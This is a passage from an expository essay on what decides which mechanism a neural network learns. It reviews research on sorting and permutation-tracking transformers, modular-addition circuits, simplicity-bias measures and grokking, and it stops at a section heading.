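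This matters for long lists because their numbers are closer together. If a list contains $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours after sorting is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16, 2 in a list of 128, and 1 in a list of 256. Most gaps in a long list are therefore sizes that are rare in training. At eight times the training length, the first layer spreads its attention over an average of 8.7 numbers in a one-stage network and 3.1 in a two-stage network.

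One-stage networks also fail on lists of the training length when the numbers are consecutive, such as 101 to 116 in random order. Random training lists almost never look like that. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks on longer lists of 64 numbers out of 256, where small gaps are common, and even one-stage networks then sorted consecutive numbers correctly. But networks trained on long lists had trouble with large gaps, which were now rare in training.

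### Steering the choice

The researchers tested whether they could control which solution a network learns by changing the standard deviation of one layer's starting weights. They trained 100 networks for each setting, on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128. When the standard deviation was 0.01 in both layers, 26% of the networks became two-stage. All of them did when it was raised to 0.013 in the second layer, and none did when it was raised to 0.012 in the first layer instead.

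Their explanation resembles gradient starvation. Larger starting weights produce larger initial gradients, so the layer that starts larger may develop useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task before the second learns anything, little error remains to train the second. In one-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number that the network goes on to write, which is consistent with its having had little error to train on. The researchers call this explanation plausible but haven't shown that it is the cause.

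When both layers start with very small weights, about half the networks become two-stage, and when both start with very large weights, almost none do. Between these extremes, some scales produce more of one solution and some more of the other, with no obvious pattern. If only the second layer's starting scale is raised too far, some of the resulting two-stage networks rely too heavily on that layer and do somewhat worse on long lists.

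Task difficulty and network width also matter. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers, nearly every network was one-stage, and with 512, most were two-stage. Width is the length of the list of values that represents each number. With the vocabulary fixed at 256, the share of two-stage networks fell from 100% at a width of 32 to zero at a width of 80. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a wide network can tell numbers apart using smaller weights, which training reaches more easily when the starting weights are small. Weight size also matters in the third view, but there it determines where training ends rather than how easily training gets there.

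A second layer doesn't always make the solution more robust. In finding the smallest number in a list, one-stage networks did better on long lists than two-stage ones. Two-stage networks made more errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. One-stage networks did worse with repeated numbers. A third task was to make up a sum by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better on this task, but the two types were less distinct.

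Deeper networks showed a similar pattern on sorting. When all four layers started at the same scale, none of 50 networks worked with only the first attention layer. When the other three layers started at half that scale, 14 did, and those 14 failed on longer lists while the rest succeeded.

However, all these networks had only one attention head per layer, where a head is a unit that computes its own set of attention weights. With two heads per layer, the researchers found a setting in which every network was one-stage and sorted long lists correctly. Even single-layer networks succeeded if they had two heads. So a one-stage sorting network isn't necessarily brittle, and a different architecture can remove the problem without changing the data or the starting scale.

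### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found two mechanisms that language models use to track the changing order of a set of objects. The model reads a sequence of reshuffles of three or five objects and gives the current order after each one, a task called permutation composition. Many other problems that require tracking a changing situation can be converted into the five-object version.

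A model could apply the reshuffles one at a time, but it doesn't have to. Composition is associative, which means that grouping doesn't matter:

$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

Here $a_0$ is the first reshuffle, $a_1$ the second, and so on. In the associative algorithm, the first layer combines neighbouring pairs, the next layer combines pairs of pairs, and each further layer doubles the number of reshuffles covered. Seven layers can cover 128 reshuffles, more than the 100 in the training sequences.

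The second mechanism, the parity-based algorithm, first finds the parity of the final order, which is easier than finding the order itself. Any reshuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time. Some reshuffles always take an even number of swaps and others always take an odd number, and this property is called parity. To find the parity of the final order, a model only has to check whether the number of odd reshuffles is even or odd, without following any object. This rules out half the possible orders, leaving three of the six when there are three objects. The model does this in its early layers, then works out which of the remaining orders is correct by combining reshuffles in groups, as the associative algorithm does.

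Li and colleagues told the two apart by patching and probing. In the patching test, they changed the first reshuffle in a sequence, ran a model on it, and restored the original internal values for the first $t$ positions at one layer. In both types of model, the number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it should if each layer combines longer groups. In parity-based models, however, restoring an intermediate number of positions recovered only part of the answer. The model regained some information about the order of the objects but got its parity wrong.

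The probe results were consistent with this. Probes could read the parity from the early layers of parity-based models, but in associative models only from the last layer or not at all. Some early-layer attention heads in parity-based models attended mainly to odd reshuffles, and the researchers found no such heads in associative models. They caution that a model using either algorithm must show that algorithm's signatures, but that finding the signatures doesn't prove the model uses it. They found no sign of the step-by-step method.

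Both types of model gave correct answers up to some length, usually near the training length, and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate at longer lengths. In parity-based models, the parity was still correct at lengths where the full answer was wrong, so the failure came from the remaining step, which Li and colleagues suspect relies partly on memorised patterns.

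### What earlier training changes

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which of the two algorithms a model learned. To study other influences, the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes from random weights or from weights already trained on ordinary text. Architecture and earlier training had a large effect, while size had little.

They also trained some models on a preliminary task. In one version, the models learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents. The symbols were the names of the reshuffles, and each document favoured some over others according to a few made-up topics, so there was no shuffle to follow. In another version, the models learned to predict only the parity of the final order. The table shows which algorithm the models then learned for three objects.

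| Earlier training | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None | about half of each | mostly parity-based |
| Ordinary text | about half of each | mostly associative |
| Documents with topics | associative | associative |
| Predicting parity | parity-based | parity-based |

The last row is the easiest to explain, because a model that already calculates parity has learned the first step of the parity-based algorithm. The parity task even made Pythia models trained on ordinary text switch to that algorithm from the associative one. It is less clear why documents with topics favour the associative algorithm. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since models that first trained on random symbols learned each algorithm about as often as they did without that training.

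A more obvious remedy, training on short sequences first, failed. The researchers expected parity to be less useful on these, so they trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 reshuffles, then 25, 50 and finally 100. Two models became associative and three became parity-based. After training on 25 reshuffles, the models that became associative could already handle 50, and the others couldn't.

These results are hard to explain by learning speed alone. The associative models tended to converge faster than the parity-based ones, and to a lower loss, yet about half the GPT-2 models ended up with the slower, more brittle parity-based algorithm. If networks simply learned whichever complete solution they could learn fastest, they should have learned the more robust associative one.

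A defender of the second view could reply that parity is only part of a solution. Parity-based models learned it first, across the full training length, and only then learned to predict the exact order. Learning parity early could have reduced the error enough to change how the models learned the rest. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why other models trained on the same data learned parity and order together. To explain that, the defender would have to say how the models differed at the start.

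### When circuits compete

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied the effects of learning order and starting weights in transformers that predict the next symbol from an earlier occurrence of the current one. After A B … A, the answer is usually B. A network can memorise that B tends to follow A, or it can look back through the sequence and copy whatever followed A last time. Only the second method works for symbols the network hasn't seen before.

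In their experiments, the network memorised common pairs first. They proved that, once it has, the average gradient that trains the look-back circuit shrinks by a factor of approximately

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of symbols too rare to memorise and $f_v$ is how often a common symbol has an unusual successor. If these are 10% and 5%, the look-back circuit receives 14.5% of the gradient it would otherwise get. The proof applies to simplified transformers with a large vocabulary, after memorisation is nearly complete. It is another case of gradient starvation, with the strength of the effect depending on how many exceptions the data contain.

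A second experiment isolated the role of the starting weights. Looking back takes two attention layers, so a network with three layers can do it with the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. The researchers varied two aspects of the starting weights and recorded which pair the trained network used. Near some of the boundaries between outcomes, a tiny change in the starting weights could change which pair the network used.

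The size of a circuit's own starting weights didn't reliably predict whether it would win. For example, the circuit in the first and second layers needed a large starting value in a component of a competing circuit to win. Musat and colleagues suggest that strengthening this competitor suppressed the third possible circuit, which would otherwise have won. All three circuits carry out the same look-back procedure, so their competition affects where the mechanism forms, not whether it is robust.

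### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition once seemed the clearest example of a task that networks can solve with either of two algorithms. One, the Clock, adds angles, and the other, the Pizza, averages two points on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, with attention that was either learned or fixed to treat both numbers equally. They reported that transformers with learned attention typically used the Clock, and those with fixed attention typically used the Pizza.

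The difference should show in how strongly a network supports the correct answer. If a network scores each candidate answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms predict

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. The additional factor makes a Pizza's score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. On a twelve-hour clock, the score for the correct answer is 0.97 when the numbers are one hour apart, 0.26 when they are five apart and zero when they are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. In one of the Pizza networks, a single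 circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

Zhong and colleagues then blended learned and fixed attention in varying proportions. As the learned share increased, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Architecture therefore seemed to determine which algorithm the networks learned.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenged that conclusion by examining whole groups of neurons together. Earlier work had shown that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

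$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R)$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles for the two numbers and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are fixed shifts. They proved that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a group, the group's values form the flat disc of the Pizza. If the shifts vary independently, the values form a doughnut, and flattening the doughnut in a particular way gives the disc. Under the assumptions of the proof, the Clock's representation can't occur in that layer.

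They checked these assumptions on hundreds of networks of each type. If the shifts are equal, a neuron should respond most strongly when $a = b$, and most neurons came close to this whether the attention was learned or fixed. On a measure of how much two collections of neurons differ, the learned and fixed types were 0.02 apart, while each was about 0.1 from a simpler network that just adds its two inputs.

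*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes more broadly what the two types share. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. The network combines the groups to pick one answer, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders.

The reanalysis makes the Clock and the Pizza poor evidence that architecture determines which algorithm a network learns, but it doesn't show that every network solves modular addition the same way. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the others largely unanalysed.

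This example is weak evidence about brittleness because 59 numbers allow only 3,481 possible questions, and both types of network answer all of them correctly. The sorting and shuffling results are better evidence for the fourth view because the mechanisms in those cases give different answers on inputs that matter.

### The same algorithm in more neurons

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues changed the learning rule while keeping the data and the starting weights the same. They use "learning rule" to mean the method that assigns each neuron its share of the error, together with the optimiser that uses those shares to update the weights. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 31 under conditions that produce grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it starts answering new ones correctly.

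They measured how widely the first hidden layer shared the computation. If $a_j$ is the size of the weights leading out of neuron $j$, the effective number of neurons is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This measure equals the total number of neurons when all their outgoing weights are the same size, and 1 when only one neuron has any outgoing weight. With the optimiser Adam, networks used about 154 of 256 neurons by this measure. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, the number rose to about 254.

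Both versions passed several tests for the same algorithm. A simple cosine formula, fitted to a network's outputs on the training pairs, gave the correct answer for every new pair. Adding the Pizza's extra factor to the formula explained almost none of the remaining variation. This doesn't contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because these networks receive the two numbers through separate inputs, the arrangement that produced the doughnut.

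The additional neurons came into use because the balance between weight decay and the learning signal changed. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and the learning signal for some neurons is too weak to offset it. Reducing the decay for those neurons, without changing the gradients, also spread the computation across the layer.

The number of neurons a network uses affects its behavior even when the algorithm stays the same. Networks that used more neurons tolerated random deletions better. Those that used fewer had spare neurons and learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the others. But tolerance to internal damage is different from tolerance to unfamiliar inputs, and the experiment doesn't show that spreading a computation across more neurons makes it less of a shortcut.

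The learning rule had a larger effect in some other cases. Networks trained with three established alternatives to ordinary gradient descent memorised the training pairs, fitting them perfectly but still getting almost every new pair wrong after 15,000 passes. Sager and colleagues found that the rules that led to generalisation all produced the same algorithm, but the choice of rule could still determine whether a network generalised at all.

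### When the start makes a difference

Most of these results show when the other explanations apply, rather than offering a competing one. A larger first layer leads to one-stage sorting, and the proposed reason, that it learns sooner, belongs to the second view. Earlier training on predicting parity makes parity more available when the main task begins. In each case, the starting state changes which mechanism has the advantage, and one of the other views has to explain why that advantage lasts.

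Raising one layer's starting scale by 30% leaves the available sorting solutions unchanged, yet the share of two-stage networks rises from 26% to 100%. This conflicts with any claim that the data and architecture alone determine the outcome. It also somewhat challenges the first view's counting argument. That argument is compatible with some effect, since it involves counting weights drawn from the starting distribution. But Gatmiry and colleagues didn't estimate how much of the weight space each solution fills, so it's hard to say whether counting would predict such a large shift.

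Random starts seem to matter most when two mechanisms are closely matched. The cues in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments were not, and all three architectures relied on colour from every random start. Their retraining tests suggest that a network can keep a less favoured mechanism if its starting weights are close enough to it, but random weights rarely are. Training several copies and choosing the best might therefore work for sorting but would probably fail for colour and shape.

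The evidence for close matches comes mostly from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, or somewhat larger language models trained further on one artificial task. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether random starting weights also determine which mechanism larger models learn from natural data.

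## Is the brittle mechanism always the simpler one?

The first view, that training favours the simplest solution that fits, explains shortcuts only if the brittle mechanism is the simpler one. If simpler means using fewer attention layers, the brittle mechanism was simpler in the sorting networks, where one-stage solutions failed on long lists, but not in finding the smallest number in a list, where one-stage solutions did better than two-stage ones. Other measures of simplicity can lead to a different conclusion.

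### Two measures that disagree

As *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out, researchers use several measures of simplicity that aren't equivalent. Those described so far include description length, the smallest network that can learn a cue, the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, and the local learning coefficient. Another is frequency, or how rapidly a function's output rises and falls as its input changes. For functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, a related measure is sensitivity:

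$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big(f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. A function that always gives the same output has sensitivity 0. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s is odd or even, has the highest possible sensitivity, $n$, because flipping any bit changes the output.

These measures often agree. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) found that frequency and compressibility were closely correlated across networks with random weights. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) expects most measures to agree except on carefully constructed functions.

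Parity is one of the exceptions. Suppose each input has 16 bits and is labelled "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s among eight particular bits. A training set of 8,000 random examples covers about 7,500 of the 65,536 possible inputs. A network could learn the parity rule, or it could memorise the examples and output "even" for every other input.

| | Parity rule | Memorised examples |
|---|---|---|
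| Description length | about 14 bits, plus a short instruction | thousands of bits |
| Sensitivity | 8 | about 1.7 |

The rule is short because 14 bits are enough to specify one of the 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16. The memorising function needs a long list, but it outputs "odd" for only about 6% of inputs, so flipping a bit rarely changes its output. The brittle solution is therefore much more complex by description length but simpler by sensitivity.

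The networks that Paren trained on this task learned the rule and got every new input right, so low sensitivity alone can't explain what they learned. But memorising fails even on new data from the same source, so it isn't a shortcut. A better test needs a brittle solution that does well on such data.

### Fewer layers than steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied solutions of this kind. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another:

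$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after step $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the input at that step, and $\delta$ is the transition rule. For example, a light switch has the states "on" and "off" and the inputs "press" and "leave alone". Applying the rule one input at a time takes $T$ steps for $T$ inputs, but a transformer usually has far fewer than $T$ layers.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers, $D$, grows more slowly than the sequence length, $T$, so that $D/T$ approaches zero. Such a shortcut can be correct for every sequence, so "shallow solution" is a clearer name here. They proved that every finite automaton has a shallow solution with $O(\log T)$ layers. This solution groups transitions in the same way as the associative algorithm for reshuffles.

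Many automata need even fewer layers. A class called solvable automata can be broken down into counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that the input can overwrite. If $|Q|$ is the number of states, a transformer can simulate such an automaton with

$$O(|Q|^2 \log |Q|)$$

layers, however long the sequence is, although the layers may have to be extremely wide. Tracking a walker on a line with a wall at each end takes only two layers. Tracking reshuffles of five objects is harder. Liu and colleagues proved that no fixed number of layers of reasonable width is enough, unless two classes of circuits (TC⁰ and NC¹) turn out to be equal, which they consider unlikely.

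A single layer can solve the light switch task. Attention adds up the presses, and the rest of the layer determines whether the total is odd or even. With ordinary activation functions, the rest of the layer has to memorise an answer for each total, so 100 inputs require a table with 101 entries. The step-by-step solution uses 100 layers, each applying the same four-entry rule (two states times two inputs). Which solution is simpler therefore depends on whether we count layers or entries in the rule.

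Which mechanism is simpler also depends on the architecture. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so it has to learn the four-entry rule only once. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer and would have to learn the rule 100 times.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs scored over 99% on new sequences from the same source, although training was unstable. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when 1s became more or less common than in training. A table with gaps would produce the same drop. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only about one sequence in 11 million has more than 75 ones, and the networks saw at most a million sequences.

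Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped, but didn't solve the problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy in both tests.

The researchers then trained transformers to write down each intermediate state and read it back, while biasing attention towards recent positions. These transformers learned the step-by-step solution and kept perfect accuracy on unfamiliar proportions and longer sequences. They are slower, however, because they can no longer process all the inputs at once.

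The shallow solution is brittle because training fills in only part of the table, not because it has few layers, since an exact shallow solution exists. Liu and colleagues note that a periodic activation function, such as a sine wave, would make the table unnecessary. A later experiment in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* supports this idea. An algorithm designed an activation function for modular addition that resembled a sine wave, and networks using it learned about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.

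In Li and colleagues' later work on reshuffles, the more brittle algorithm doesn't look simpler. It relies on parity and needs two procedures, while the more robust associative algorithm needs only one.

### Parity features of different lengths

Paren used parity to vary the availability and predictivity of features separately. Each feature is a string $x$ of $d$ bits, and a hidden list $h$ marks the half of them that matter. The feature gives the answer

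$$\big(\langle x, h\rangle + \text{Bernoulli}(1-\alpha)\big) \bmod 2$$

where $\langle x, h\rangle$ counts the 1s among the marked bits. The second term is random noise that reverses the answer with probability $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is the feature's predictivity. Longer features are less available because there are more ways to choose the bits that matter, from 6 for a four-bit feature to 924 for a 12-bit one.

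Paren compared a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network. With 8,000 examples of a single noiseless feature, both reliably learned 16-bit features. With 80,000, the MLP could learn 22-bit features, but the transformer did worse than it had with 8,000. On 18-bit features, it barely beat guessing even on its training data. The more varied examples had slowed its training. When Paren increased the training steps along with the data, the transformer learned 20-bit features from 240,000 examples.

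The transformer handled noisy features better, while the MLP handled long ones better and was more likely to memorise noise. So length alone doesn't determine how simple a feature is for a given network. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and the two networks used different training settings.

A network can learn to use the less available feature if that feature is more predictive and there are enough data. In one experiment, Paren fixed the reliability of an eight-bit feature at 85% and varied the length and reliability of a second feature. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, even when it was longer.

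With fewer examples, networks often failed to learn the more reliable feature. Paren combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one longer feature that was always right. A majority vote of the short features would be right only 68% of the time. Yet with 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and usually failed to learn the reliable feature if it had ten or more bits. They must have memorised many of the examples that the short features got wrong.

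Surprisingly, the simplest short features did the least harm. When the short features had only two bits each, the networks could learn reliable features of up to 12 bits. This may be because shorter features give the networks less irrelevant detail to memorise. Five two-bit features have 1,024 possible combinations, while five six-bit features have about a billion. If memorisation is the reason, the third view explains this result better than simplicity does.

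Paren also generated new examples at every step, which made memorising impossible. The MLP improved, but the transformer often got worse and still didn't learn the reliable feature when that feature was long.

### Where the preference comes from

Teney and colleagues tested whether untrained networks favour simple functions. They gave networks random weights and recorded their outputs across a grid of inputs. Almost all ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, the outputs became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

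Among the other components, layer normalisation (rescaling the internal values) and residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) made functions simpler. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, made the functions more complex. The network's width didn't affect their complexity.

The researchers then tested whether they could use this to change which feature a trained network relied on. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and either was enough to predict the label. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant $\alpha$, which here has nothing to do with predictivity:

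$$x \leftarrow \phi\big(\alpha(Wx+b)\big)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are a layer's weights and offsets, and $\phi$ is its activation function. With tanh, Gaussian and sine functions, small values of $\alpha$ led networks to use the colour, intermediate values helped them learn the digit, and larger values made them worse at the digit again. So more complexity isn't always better, even when the robust feature is the complex one.

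A network's architecture seems to affect the complexity of the solution it learns more than the complexity of its starting function does. Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function, and training still didn't produce a complex solution.

Training adds its own bias. In the tiled-image experiments in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changing the activation function could make networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digit.

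Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analysed how training can produce such a bias in networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first the output is close to zero, so every example has about the same gradient and the neurons hardly affect each other. A neuron with incoming weights $v$ then grows at a rate that depends on

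$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi(v, x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1) and $\phi(v,x_i)$ is the neuron's response to example $i$. Neurons pointing in the directions where $|G|$ is largest soon dominate. A wide network therefore behaves like a small one, whose size depends on the data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on four clusters of points. The left and right clusters had one label and the top and bottom clusters had the other, so no single straight line separates the labels. In a network of 4,096 neurons, almost all ended up pointing in one of four directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. They also proved that further training keeps only those directions, assuming that a four-neuron network converges as it did in their experiments.

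Their test on images suggests that long training can make complex features harder to recover. They trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of images, a digit and a photograph, that both predicted the label. At intervals, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's last-layer values, using new pairs in which only the photograph predicted the label. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone, and then fell by about eight points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data. Without a penalty on its weights, the classifier didn't lose accuracy, but it needed much larger weights. The network therefore probably still encoded the photographs, but more weakly.

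### Can simplicity predict a network's choice?

Defenders of the first view can reply that simplicity depends on the network. Marty and colleagues define description length this way because a learning algorithm may have built-in knowledge that makes some rules shorter to describe. By this definition, telling whether a count is odd or even is complex for a ReLU network but simple for one that uses sine waves.

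This reply is reasonable, but it could become circular. If "simple for this network" just means "what this network learns", the first view can't be wrong. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that some earlier work measured the bias by comparing accuracy on spurious and robust features. That comparison shows which features the network prefers, but not why. To explain the preference, researchers have to measure simplicity before they see which mechanism the network learns.

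Marty and colleagues measured each feature separately, as Scimeca and colleagues did with image cues. But neither measure distinguishes a simple feature from one that is easy to learn.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a test that didn't depend on learning speed. They trained transformers on strings of bits after random noise had flipped some bits but left the labels unchanged. Noise can make a simpler function the best predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit 30% of the time. When the network sees three 1s, the original bits were all 1 only 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), so always answering 0 is the best strategy. The wrong function then has the lower loss, so a network can learn it without any preference for simplicity.

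To isolate that preference, Peters and colleagues built a task in which the true function and a much less sensitive one predicted the noisy data about equally well. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, which gives wrong answers on clean inputs. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of the network's sensitivity from its loss, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of multiples. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data.

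Because the researchers used sensitivity to design the trap, this result supports the first view better than a measure chosen afterwards would. However, it covers only one artificial task, and the parity example shows that sensitivity doesn't always predict the outcome. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* lists as an open problem how to predict, before training, whether an architecture suits a dataset.

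Sorting is harder for the defenders to explain. Gatmiry and colleagues got both solutions from the same architecture and data, so a measure that depends only on those two things can't predict which solution a particular run will reach. The local learning coefficient can't either, because it describes the loss around a finished solution and doesn't depend on where training began. To predict the outcome, a measure would also have to include the starting weights.

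## Can further training replace one mechanism with another?

On the second view, the feature a network learns first leaves little error for other features to reduce, so an early choice should be hard to undo. On the third view, the opposite is true of linear classifiers, whose weights slowly drift towards the same solution whatever they learned first. In experiments, networks have changed mechanism long after fitting their training data. Some replaced memorised answers with a general rule, and others replaced a general rule with one that works only on the training tasks.

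### From memorised answers to a general rule

Power and colleagues reported the change from memorising to generalising in 2021 and called it grokking. Suppose we train a network to add numbers modulo 113 on a sample of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answers every training pair correctly but gets most other pairs wrong. After many more passes through the same training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rises to 100%.

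Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, assume that the network can form two circuits. One memorises the training pairs, and the other does the addition and so works for any pair. On the training pairs, both circuits raise the output for the correct answer. Training with weight decay minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

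where $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. The first term falls as the output for the correct answer grows, and the second rises with the weights needed to produce that output. A circuit is efficient if it produces a large output with a small weight norm. Moving some of the output from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one can lower the second term without changing the first.

Suppose the adding circuit requires a squared norm of 1 to produce an output of 1, the memorising circuit requires 4, and the network must produce a total output of 5. If each circuit has one layer, doubling its output quadruples its squared norm. Memorising alone then requires a squared norm of 100 and adding alone requires 25, but the minimum is 20, with 4 units of output from adding and 1 from memorising. If each circuit has two layers, doubling its output only doubles its squared norm. Memorising alone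 then requires 20, and adding alone requires 5, which is less than any mixture. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes, a mixture and adding alone, are possible in their simplified model.

Efficiency doesn't explain the delay, so the account must also assume that the adding circuit is slower to learn. The researchers checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, its strength started to grow noticeably only after about 2,500 steps, and it then replaced the memorised table. The delay disappeared when they made the two tables equally fast to learn, and the general table never gained strength when they made it less efficient.

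### Why memorising becomes more expensive

Each new training pair adds something to memorise, but the adding circuit already gives the right answer for it. If memorising costs $c$ per example and the general circuit costs a fixed amount $G$, the two costs are equal at

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{G}{c}$$

examples. Real costs needn't grow in a straight line, but Varma and colleagues expect a critical dataset size of this kind. Memorising is cheaper below it and the general circuit is cheaper above it.

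"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compared the weight norm that one-layer transformers need to produce a given output size when they memorise and when they use a general circuit. The memorising networks were trained on pairs with random answers, so they could only memorise. In the general networks, over 95% of the output came from the known addition algorithm. The memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the number of training pairs increased, while the general networks didn't. The required norm varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed less than some general ones.

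The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which the researchers call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on only some of them. If enough pairs remained, the networks stayed accurate on the removed ones. Below a threshold, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, even though they had added no new examples that could have interfered. The threshold barely depended on the strength of weight decay, $\alpha$. The theory predicts this, because changing $\alpha$ changes both circuits' penalties by the same factor.

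Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up using both, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with only partial accuracy on new pairs. One of them reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, so the sharp threshold in ungrokking is better evidence for it.

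Even that threshold doesn't show that weight norm is the cause. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) explains ungrokking by changes in the loss landscape. On this account, the training data determine whether the general solution, the memorised solution or both are local optima. When both are, a network can stay at the general solution if the learning rate is small, but can move to the memorised one if the rate is large.

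Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking in terms of the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. In the small networks they analyse, the general solution has a lower $\lambda$ than the memorised one, so singular learning theory favours it when both have nearly zero loss. They attribute the timing of the switch from the memorised solution to the general one to the dynamics of gradient descent, which $\lambda$ doesn't describe.

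### Does grokking need weight decay?

Moderate weight decay usually helps. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network with 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10. The network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at a strength of 0.1, and in none at 1.0, where the penalty prevented learning. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), making the decay ten times stronger shortened a fully connected network's average grokking delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000.

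Studies disagree about whether networks grok without weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found no grokking in networks learning several modular tasks at once. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found it in modular addition and subtraction, even though the networks' total weight norm kept rising, so grokking doesn't require the total norm to fall. The efficiency account can still hold, because efficiency is the norm needed for a given output, and without weight decay the outputs can grow too. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for training without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent's own bias towards efficient solutions has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker.

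Weight decay may matter less once a network has learned the general rule. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had grokked a bracket-matching task lost only 0.009 in accuracy when the researchers removed the decay and continued training. This may not hold over longer periods. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that a network trained throughout without decay learned to generalise and later lost the ability, while a decay of 0.01 kept test accuracy stable.

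Grokking shows that a network can abandon a mechanism that already fits its training data, although memorised answers aren't a shortcut.

### A general solution that fades

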